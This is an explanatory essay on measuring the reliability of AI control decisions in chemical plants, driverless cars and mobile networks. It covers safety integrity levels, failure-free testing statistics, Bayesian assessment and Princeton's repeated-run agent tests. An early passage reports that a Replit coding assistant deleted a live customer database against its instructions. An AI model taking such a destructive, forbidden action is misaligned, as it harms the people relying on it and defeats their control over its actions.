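# Dependable real-time decisions by AI in plants, vehicles and communications networks: capability and reliability over time

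## What it means for an AI decision to be dependable

In engineering, dependability is the trust that people can justifiably place in the service a system delivers. Engineers developed the idea for computers and the equipment around them, but it applies equally to AI systems that make control decisions, such as how far to open a valve in a chemical plant, when a driverless car should brake, or what share of radio capacity a mobile network should give to a phone. These systems often make many decisions a second for years. A wrong decision can kill someone, and people usually don't have time to check each one.

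In 2025 an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live customer database, although its instructions forbade it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several cases in which developers had judged a system capable before it failed in use. The assistant could write and run working programs. An emergency shut-off valve on a chemical reactor can do nothing except close when the pressure passes a limit, but its owner may have to show that it will fail to close less than once in a thousand times. The valve is far less capable than the assistant, but it is the only one of the two whose failure rate has been established.

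Rabanser and colleagues treat capability and reliability as independent, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be very reliable within its limits. In their tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

### Capability, reliability and the other attributes

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as an average success rate on a set of tasks, which does not show whether failures are predictable. For example, two driving systems might each choose correctly in 99% of test situations. If one always fails when a low sun shines straight into the camera, and only then, engineers can find that weakness and keep the car off the road at those hours. If the other fails at random, restricting where it is used will not make it fail less often. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*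 (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) states that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This probability falls as the period gets longer. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 99.2% chance of running through an eight-hour shift without failure, but only about a one in 6,400 chance of running continuously for a year.

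The standard vocabulary grew out of work that a joint committee of computer engineers began in 1980. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out the version of 2004, in which reliability is one of several attributes of dependability. Their short definitions are these:

- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service.
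- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A controller that stops for one second in every hour and then restarts is available 99.97% of the time, yet it never completes a two-hour run. A driverless car that never leaves the depot is safe but useless. Avižienis and colleagues also give a second definition of dependability, as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition makes the judgement involved clearer, because someone outside the system, whether a regulator, a customer or the public, has to decide what is acceptable.

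### Decision errors and dangerous failures

A decision error is a single wrong output. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain of events that explains why most decision errors in a well-built installation hurt nobody. The chain begins with a fault, such as a loose cable or a gap in the training data. When something activates the fault, it produces an error, which means part of the system's state is now wrong. If the error reaches the service that others receive, the system has failed. The chain repeats at every level of a machine, so a wrong output from an AI component is a failure of that component but only an internal error for the car or plant around it.

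Whether the error spreads further depends partly on redundancy. Designers may have added a second sensor or a safety monitor, a separate component that can overrule the AI. Redundancy can also be accidental, since it is hard to build a system without any. The error also goes no further if the system never uses the wrong value or overwrites it in time.

Plant engineers distinguish dangerous failures, which can lead to injury or death unless something else prevents it, from safe failures, also called nuisance trips. An accuracy score counts both equally as mistakes. But if an AI controller shuts down a reactor for no reason, the company loses a day's production, while if it keeps the reactor running as the pressure climbs, people may die.

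Safe and dangerous failures are harder to separate in vehicles. IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for process plants (IEC, 2003), notes that in some situations a safe state lasts only while control continues. Switching off the controller of a car in the fast lane, for example, would not make the car safe. Needless hard braking that is harmless on an empty road can cause a pile-up on a busy one. Counting dangerous failures therefore requires working out what each of the model's outputs would do given where the machinery is at that moment, because the outputs alone don't show which failures are dangerous.

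It also matters whether a failure can be detected. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that the system signals from those that it does not, and a halt from continued but erratic service. If a controller goes silent, other equipment can detect this and take over. A trained model's failures tend to be harder to detect, because the model keeps producing outputs of the right form and in the plausible range, some of which are wrong, without triggering an alarm.

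### What a reliability claim has to contain

The statement "this car's emergency braking is 99.99% reliable" cannot be tested because it lacks three things, which Pan and colleagues draw as a triangle: a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. For the braking system, the failure definition would settle whether needless stops count as failures along with missed pedestrians. The operating envelope covers the conditions for which the developer specifies and tests the system and in which the operator may use it, perhaps dry city streets by day at under 50 km/h. The evidence would combine tests before release with monitoring afterwards.

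Pan and colleagues' worked case shows how much the results depend on these choices. It uses the records of four companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. It counts each disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode, as a failure and measures exposure by distance driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58, at 0.593 per thousand miles, so comparing counts alone would reverse the ranking of these two companies. Pan and colleagues concede that even the rate misses hazardous driving when nobody took over.

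Much of this is ordinary reliability engineering, and the triangle is more a checklist than a new idea. AI mainly affects the third corner, because evidence holds only for the configuration that produced it and developers change AI systems often. Pan and colleagues want every change to a model, prompt, tool or policy to trigger a new test of whatever the change affects.

They also want to count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the matter to a person. That is sensible for an assistant that drafts maintenance instructions. It works badly for a car halfway round a bend, where declining to decide is a poor decision unless another controller is ready to take over.

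### Real time

A real-time decision has a deadline, and a right answer that comes after it counts as wrong. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail in its content, its timing or both, and a timing failure can be early or late. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so if the correct command to brake comes half a second late, the car travels 15 metres further before it brakes.

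How fast a real-time decision must be depends on the process. A tank that takes twenty minutes to overflow leaves even a slow computer plenty of time, while a mobile network may have to allocate its radio capacity within a thousandth of a second. The natural measure is the process safety time, the interval between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. The AI can use only part of that interval, because sensing the fault and acting on the decision also take time. If harm follows two seconds after the fault, the sensors need 0.2 seconds to register the change and the valve needs 1.2 seconds to close, the AI has 0.6 seconds to decide, before subtracting any margin. IEC therefore requires the specification of a plant's safety system to state how quickly the system must bring the process to a safe state.

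Many accuracy tests set no time limit, so they can count an answer as correct even when it would have failed in operation by arriving too late. Reporting the average response time does little to fix this, because the harm comes from rare slow answers. Finding the worst-case response time requires a separate analysis.

### Requirements per demand and per hour

Engineers state a reliability requirement in one of two ways. For a protective function that is idle most of the time, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. For a function that runs continuously, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

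IEC distinguishes the two modes by whether a dangerous failure can lead to a hazard on its own. In demand mode, a dangerous failure of the protective function creates a hazard only if the process or its ordinary control system also fails. For example, a shut-off valve can be stuck for months without causing harm until the pressure rises. In continuous mode, the failure leads to a hazard by itself unless someone acts. Steering a car is a continuous function, and so are most of the tasks proposed for AI controllers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the boundary at one demand a year, and IEC likewise recommends the continuous-mode criteria above that frequency.

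In demand mode, the accident rate is roughly the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. If a demand occurs every ten years and a valve fails once in a thousand demands, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years. For a function that operates continuously, no such multiplication lowers the accident rate.

Both modes have four bands of required reliability, the safety integrity levels or SILs. Level 4 is the strictest. IEC sets these limits:

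| Safety integrity level | Demand mode: average probability of failure on demand | Demand mode: factor by which the function reduces risk | Continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
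| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Secondary accounts often get these figures wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is the lower limit of the demand-mode band rather than the upper limit. Even HSE puts the best claim for a low-demand SIL 4 system at 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the band's lower limit. Mixing up the columns is a worse error, because one gives a probability per demand and the other a rate per hour.

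Two further rules bear on AI. First, a plant's ordinary control system that was not built to the safety standard cannot be credited with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one in about eleven years. Both IEC and HSE apply that limit, and it would cover an AI controller too, even one with excellent test scores. Second, IEC holds that statistics cannot quantify systematic failures, its term for design mistakes, including those in software, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Hardware, by contrast, wears out at random times but at predictable rates. The errors of a trained model look much more like systematic failures than like hardware wear. An hourly failure figure for such a model is therefore a target, and showing that the model meets it takes more than adding up component failure rates.

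Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flight. That rate, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is the lower edge of the continuous SIL 4 band.

### From failures per hour to errors per decision

A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If 99.99% of them are correct, which would be an excellent score on most AI benchmarks, it still makes an average of 3.6 errors an hour.

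Now suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in continuous mode. If every error were dangerous, the permitted error probability per decision would be

10⁻⁷ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

The controller's actual error probability is 10⁻⁴, about 36 million times higher than the limit allows. The limit is not too strict, because even at exactly 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a thousand such controllers running all year would together produce nearly one dangerous failure.

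This calculation overstates the problem, because a single wrong decision among the ten made each second rarely does lasting harm. A car has inertia and its steering takes time to respond, so the next decision often corrects a wrong one. If harm requires three wrong decisions in a row and errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². Such runs would occur about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, so the same controller would comfortably meet the limit.

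That result holds only if errors occur independently. Consecutive decisions are based on almost the same scene, captured by the same sensors, so whatever caused one error is probably still there a tenth of a second later. If average accuracy stays at 99.99% but each error has an even chance of leading straight to another, errors come in runs with an average length of two. The 3.6 errors an hour then form 1.8 runs, and a quarter of those reach three or more errors. This gives 0.45 harmful runs an hour, or roughly one every two hours. The rate of harm is more than ten million times higher than with independent errors, although the benchmark score is the same.

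There is little direct evidence of how strongly real errors cluster. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which researchers injected errors into a car's object detection and into the software that works out its position. Errors in one module set off errors in others, and models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results less well. The California disengagements are weaker evidence of clustering. If such events were independent and came at a steadily changing rate, a standard measure of their scatter would be close to 1. It was 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, but only 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox. These figures come from monthly counts, and a change of routes or fleet could produce the same scatter, so they are weak evidence about errors a tenth of a second apart.

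Errors can also occur in several machines at once. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which software agents that shared a model tended to fail together, so a second copy of the same model is a weak check on the first. They warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently.

The error rate allowed per decision depends on how fast the system makes decisions, which varies by industry. The speeds below are round, illustrative figures, and real installations differ widely from them. The allowed error rates again assume a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour and treat every error as dangerous, which is least accurate for communications networks.

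| Setting and decision | Illustrative speed | Permitted errors per decision | What a wrong decision can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant: adjust a valve or pump | 1 a second | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Spoil a batch, force a needless shutdown, or let pressure build towards a release |
| Vehicle: steer or brake | 10 a second | 3 × 10⁻¹² | Cause a collision within a second or two |
| Mobile network: allocate radio capacity | 1,000 a second | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Drop connections; harm to people is mostly indirect, as when an emergency call fails |

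## Statistical theory: how much failure-free operation proves

Engineers can check that a controller stays below a limit such as 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour by running it and counting its failures. A good controller will have few or none, so they ask how long it must run without failing to support the claim that it meets the limit. Reliability theory gives a simple answer if the failure rate is constant.

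### The exposure formula

Suppose a system with a constant failure rate λ has just run for t hours without failure, which had a probability of e^(−λt). A high failure rate would have made that unlikely, and by convention engineers rule out any rate that would have allowed a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

A failure-free run of this length supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is at most λ. This means that a system with a failure rate just above λ would pass the test about one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that the tested system meets the limit, because that also depends on what else people know about the system.

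For a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, the formula gives 30,000 hours of failure-free operation, which is 3.4 years for one machine or about four months for ten identical ones. For 10⁻⁷ an hour, a thousand machines would have to run for 3.4 years. For 10⁻⁹ an hour, the target for catastrophic failures in aircraft, one machine would have to run for about 340,000 years.

These are minimum figures, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. If one failure occurs, the tester has to allow for the chance of seeing one failure as well as none, and the condition becomes e^(−λt)(1 + λt) = 0.05. The required exposure rises by more than half, and it keeps rising with each further failure:

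| Failures during the test | Exposure needed for 95% confidence | For a limit of 10⁻⁴ an hour | For a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ λ | 30,000 hours | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ λ | 47,400 hours | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ λ | 63,000 hours | 578 million miles |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ λ | 77,500 hours | 711 million miles |
| 10 | 16.96 ÷ λ | 170,000 hours | 1.56 billion miles |

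The tester has to choose a row before starting. If a tester plans for 30,000 hours and extends the test to 47,400 only because a failure has occurred, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Good systems also often fail the zero-failure test. A system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing the run without a failure, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about a quarter of the time.

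### Road deaths

The last column of the table uses the death rate on American roads in 2013, which Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took as their benchmark for driverless cars. Working at RAND, a research institute, they asked how far such cars would have to drive to match it. At 25 miles an hour around the clock, 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death would spoil the result. (One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not quite independent events and the true requirement is somewhat higher.)

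Of the claims that Kalra and Paddock considered, matching human drivers is the easiest to demonstrate. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. If the cars are 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, because the closer two rates are, the more deaths it takes to tell them apart.

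Derek Jones, who writes on evidence-based software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025. He asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. Commercial fleets such as Waymo's already accumulate miles far faster than 100 test cars could.

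Jones's arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied on the same list that it assumes a fleet already in mass operation, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. Regulators can see in retrospect that most airliner types have been safe, but at certification they can't easily tell whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before anyone corrects the design. The same applies to cars. If the 100,000 cars in Jones's fleet turned out to be no safer than human drivers, about three people would die, on average, in the first 275 million miles.

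### Why testing cannot reach the highest requirements

Researchers had come to the same conclusion about control software more than twenty years before the RAND report. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. A program is either right or wrong for each input, but its surroundings supply the inputs in an unpredictable order, so failures arrive as if at random. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive every hour, the failure rate is Kp. This description applies equally to a trained model with fixed weights.

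The two NASA researchers then considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would take over a million years, on average, to fail. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and testers rarely have more than ten copies because the equipment is expensive.

Butler and Finelli found a way to shorten testing, but it works only for systems that make decisions infrequently. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the first failure in 1.3 years instead of a million. Some decisions in process plants are infrequent enough for this. However, infrequent decisions usually take longer to compute, and somebody has to work out whether each answer was correct. For a flight controller, or a car that decides ten times a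 second, the method saves no time unless tests can run much faster than real time.

Another hope was to extrapolate from the failures seen in testing. Programmers correct the bug behind each failure and test again, and a reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the corrected program's failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs had cut one program's probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. To reach the level required for the ten-hour flight, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken 340,000 years of testing. Across the experiment's six programs, this testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

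Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug tends to take longer to find, and fixing it tends to improve reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems studied by another researcher, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Voting among several separately written programs does not reduce the testing needed, because showing that they rarely fail together takes as much testing as showing that one program rarely fails.

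Neither paper claims that software cannot be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this because very many switches had been in service, and nobody could have shown it beforehand by testing.

They also consider the strictest targets meaningful. A rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour gives roughly a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is not an excessive demand. But the aviation authorities applied that figure to everything except software faults, and their software guidance set no numerical error rate because no available method gave enough confidence in one. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC's general safety standard, IEC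 61508, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What a clean record predicts

Engineers need Bayesian statistics to calculate the chance that a system will keep working, because the 95% test does not give it. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before the test, and revise it using the results. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the case of an observer who knows nothing beforehand.

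They represented this ignorance by a flat prior, which gives every failure rate equal weight. After a failure-free run of length t₀, the revised distribution of the rate is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving for a further time t is the average of e^(−λt) over that distribution, which comes to

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of running without failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 9% chance of running for another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An observer can give a system even odds of running for another billion hours only if it has already run for a billion without failure.

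The figure of one half depends on the prior used to represent ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the flat prior rather unrealistic, and another common prior, which gives more weight to low failure rates, would put the chance at 71%. Changes of that size are negligible compared with a gap of several powers of ten.

A real observer does know something beforehand, and the pair also asked how confident an observer would need to be before the test to meet a requirement after it. In one of their examples, the requirement was an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasted 1,000 hours without a failure. The observer had to start with a 46% belief that the system would survive a million hours. The test raised this to 50%, so nearly all the final confidence was there at the start.

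### Combining the record with prior confidence

Because prior confidence matters so much, later researchers tried to make it explicit. But nobody can honestly specify a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. An assessor might only be able to defend a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is below 10⁻³", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with the assessor's statement.

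The calculation is simple when no failures have occurred. Suppose the assessor has a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a design goal g, and wants to show that it is no higher than a looser limit λ. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at g and the remaining doubt just above λ, where it is hardest to rule out. After t failure-free hours, the confidence that the system meets the limit is

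θe^(−gt) ÷ [θe^(−gt) + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)].

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. With a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures an hour and a design goal of 10⁻⁵, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The simple formula gave 30,000 hours. Strong prior confidence cuts that by almost three quarters, but an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more than 30,000 hours, because the method always uses the worst case for the other 50%.

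For road deaths, with a design goal ten times better than human drivers, 90% prior confidence lowers the requirement from 275 million miles to 76 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, though RAND's fleet of 100 cars would still need three and a half years to drive 76 million miles. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour, with the goal again ten times stricter and 90% prior confidence, the requirement is 830 million hours, or about 95,000 years.

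AI systems do fail in operation, so Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that contain failures. The assessor must then also state a plausible lower limit on the system's true failure rate. Without that limit, the least favourable prior would put all the favourable belief on a failure rate of zero, which a single failure would rule out. In the example with 80% prior confidence and a lower limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour, one failure raises the required operating time from 17,300 hours to about 85,000. The simple formula gives 47,400 hours, so using the prior can require more operating time than ignoring it.

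The conclusion then depends on whether the assessor can justify the 80% or 90%, perhaps from good design practice or earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated how little a good track record adds. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, an observer who started from ignorance should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, but this assumes that the makers had confirmed all ten earlier systems as ultra-reliable and that the new one resembles them. No one has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, let alone two neural networks.

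In 2025, Strigini considered this reasoning more realistic than RAND's, because no company would put a car on the road without taking precautions that justify some prior confidence. However, he thought strong claims were still hard to prove.

A more practical use of the method is to release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator uses the record so far to set a conservative lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without failure, and expands the service as that bound improves. This is feasible because each period is short. A fleet that has driven a million miles without a serious crash has a 91% chance of driving the next 100,000 without one, even if nothing was known about its safety beforehand. The operator limits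 the risk at each stage, but passengers and other road users still bear it while the evidence builds up.

### Asking less of the AI

Engineers can reduce the reliability they must prove for software by relying on other equipment for part of the plant's safety. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody could claim a probability of failure on demand better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, however good it was. Showing that figure with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is a large but feasible test programme.

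An AI controller could have a similarly modest target if a separate shut-off system backed it up. Suppose the AI causes a dangerous condition at most once in 10,000 hours, and the shut-off system fails to respond at most once in 1,000 demands. Together they would allow one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. The plant's owner could test the AI against its limit in 30,000 hours and the shut-off system against its own in 3,000 demands. Real demands are too rare to supply that many, so most would have to be artificial.

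Multiplying the two figures is valid only if whatever misleads the AI does not also disable the shut-off system. The shut-off system must also be able to make the process safe in time, which is realistic for a reactor vessel with a relief valve but much less so for a car in traffic.

### Counting lesser events

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so researchers can measure them sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. From these rates, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers. A developer could drive either distance before releasing a car to the public. Near misses and sudden braking happen even more often, so they can be measured even sooner.

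Estimating deaths from crash counts, however, assumes that the ratio between them is the same for the AI as for people. American drivers had about 174 reported crashes for each death. A computer that never gets tired or distracted might avoid most low-speed bumps but still, very occasionally, fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway. If it had half as many crashes as human drivers but each was twice as likely to kill, its death rate would be the same as theirs despite the fewer crashes. Only data on deaths, or at least serious injuries, can confirm the ratio for a new kind of driver, so crash counts are least reliable as a proxy before release, when people most need one.

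The definition of a crash can also reverse a comparison with human drivers. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, or 8.5 per million miles, against 1.9 per million for human drivers. But seven of the 11 were too minor to report to the authorities. Counting only the other four lowers Google's rate to 3.1 per million, while correcting for the many crashes that drivers leave unreported raises the estimate for human drivers to 3.8.

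### Whether a learned system fits the model

All these calculations assume that future operation will be like the test. Strigini concedes that this assumption is normally wrong but defends it as a best case, because evidence that would not support a claim even if nothing changed cannot support it in the real world. This is a sound reason to use the formulas to reject claims. Using them to accept a claim about a learned system requires checking the assumptions.

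The failure rate may not be constant. Butler and Finelli treat a varying rate as the harder problem, because testers must then estimate it separately for each stage of a mission. Errors may also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this with a second unknown, the probability that a system fails again immediately after a failure. If that probability is one half, errors come in runs of two on average, so the failure-free stretches between runs are longer than they would be if the same number of errors occurred independently. A tester therefore needs about twice as many failure-free decisions to support the same error rate.

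*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed figure with a risk estimate that is updated as conditions change. Its framework, proposed for uses such as convoys of self-driving vehicles, compares operating data with the training data and lowers the confidence placed in the model when the two diverge. It then combines that confidence with the other possible causes of an accident to estimate the risk. This suits a learned system better than a constant rate does. But unfamiliar data do not always lead to a wrong decision, and estimating how often they do requires records of failures under unfamiliar conditions, which are scarce.

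Test conditions also have to resemble future use. Suppose a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them in heavy rain. Those 2.75 million miles support an upper limit of 109 deaths per 100 million miles in heavy rain, a hundred times the limit for all driving. The overall limit would not apply if the operator moved the cars to a wetter city.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a test set for language models, the systems behind chatbots, may not represent the inputs that a model will meet in use. Its approach uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values. The ranges make doubt about future inputs explicit, but only data from actual use can reduce it.

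The most awkward assumption for AI developers is that the software stays the same. RAND's 100 cars would drive about 5.5 million miles in three months. If the company released new software every quarter, each version would cover only 2% of the mileage needed to show that it matched human drivers before it was replaced.

Whether miles driven before an update still count as evidence depends on what the update did. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe AI as "better than new" after repair, since developers intend each release to outperform the last. But Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems of ordinary software, after a long series of corrections, reached a point where the next correction was as likely to do harm as good. They add that there is no limit to how much damage a bad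 correction can do.

The 2026 paper on data fidelity also describes conservative Bayesian methods that carry evidence from one version of a driverless car to the next. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement. For a conventional program, an engineer can sometimes justify that assumption by inspecting the few lines that changed. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, so the evidence that the new version is no worse has to come largely from testing it.

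## Repeated laboratory runs of the same task

In a laboratory, researchers can give an AI system exactly the same task several times and count how often it succeeds, whereas situations on roads and in plants never repeat so closely. Repeated runs show whether a system that can do a task does it every time, which cannot be learned from an average over many different tasks.

### Success once and success every time

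Suppose two systems each score 50% on a set of tasks with one attempt per task. The first always solves the same half and fails the rest, while the second has an even chance of success on every attempt. If each task is run eight times, the first system solves half the tasks on all eight attempts, but the second solves only one in 256 on all eight.

One-of-k success, also written pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. All-of-k success, or pass^k, is the probability that every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

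one-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and all-of-k = p^k.

A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it succeeds in all eight only 43% of the time. A programmer who can run an assistant eight times and keep the best answer benefits from high one-of-k success, but a controller needs high all-of-k success because it acts on every decision it makes.

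The average success rate only loosely limits the all-of-eight success rate. A system that averages 90% could have an all-of-eight rate of 43% if every task is equally hard for it, or 90% if it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. If tasks are equally hard, the system would need to succeed in 99.87% of attempts to reach an all-of-eight rate of 99%.

Researchers can also score how much a system's results vary. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on one task, the outcome consistency for that task is

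(2p̂ − 1)².

The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04. One success in five also gives 0.36, because the formula treats consistent failure the same as consistent success. With few runs, the score tends to overstate the consistency of an erratic system. A system with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average over five runs instead of 0, because its results sometimes agree by chance.

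### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to language-model agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, for example by searching the web or changing a database. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and May 2026.

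The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, talking to a simulated passenger and changing bookings. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

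Rabanser and colleagues planned to run each task five times. Where the model supported it, they set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable next word each time. Results still varied. They attribute this to rounding in the computers' arithmetic and to changing loads on the providers' servers, neither of which a customer can control.

They then reworded each task in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations, and separately changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, read the records of the runs and looked for broken rules. These tests produced twelve metrics, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

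| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
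| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on reworded tasks, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
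| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare but severe violations.

### How often the results changed

Outcome consistency was low across the models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current scores. The newest model it covers is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and it has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model.

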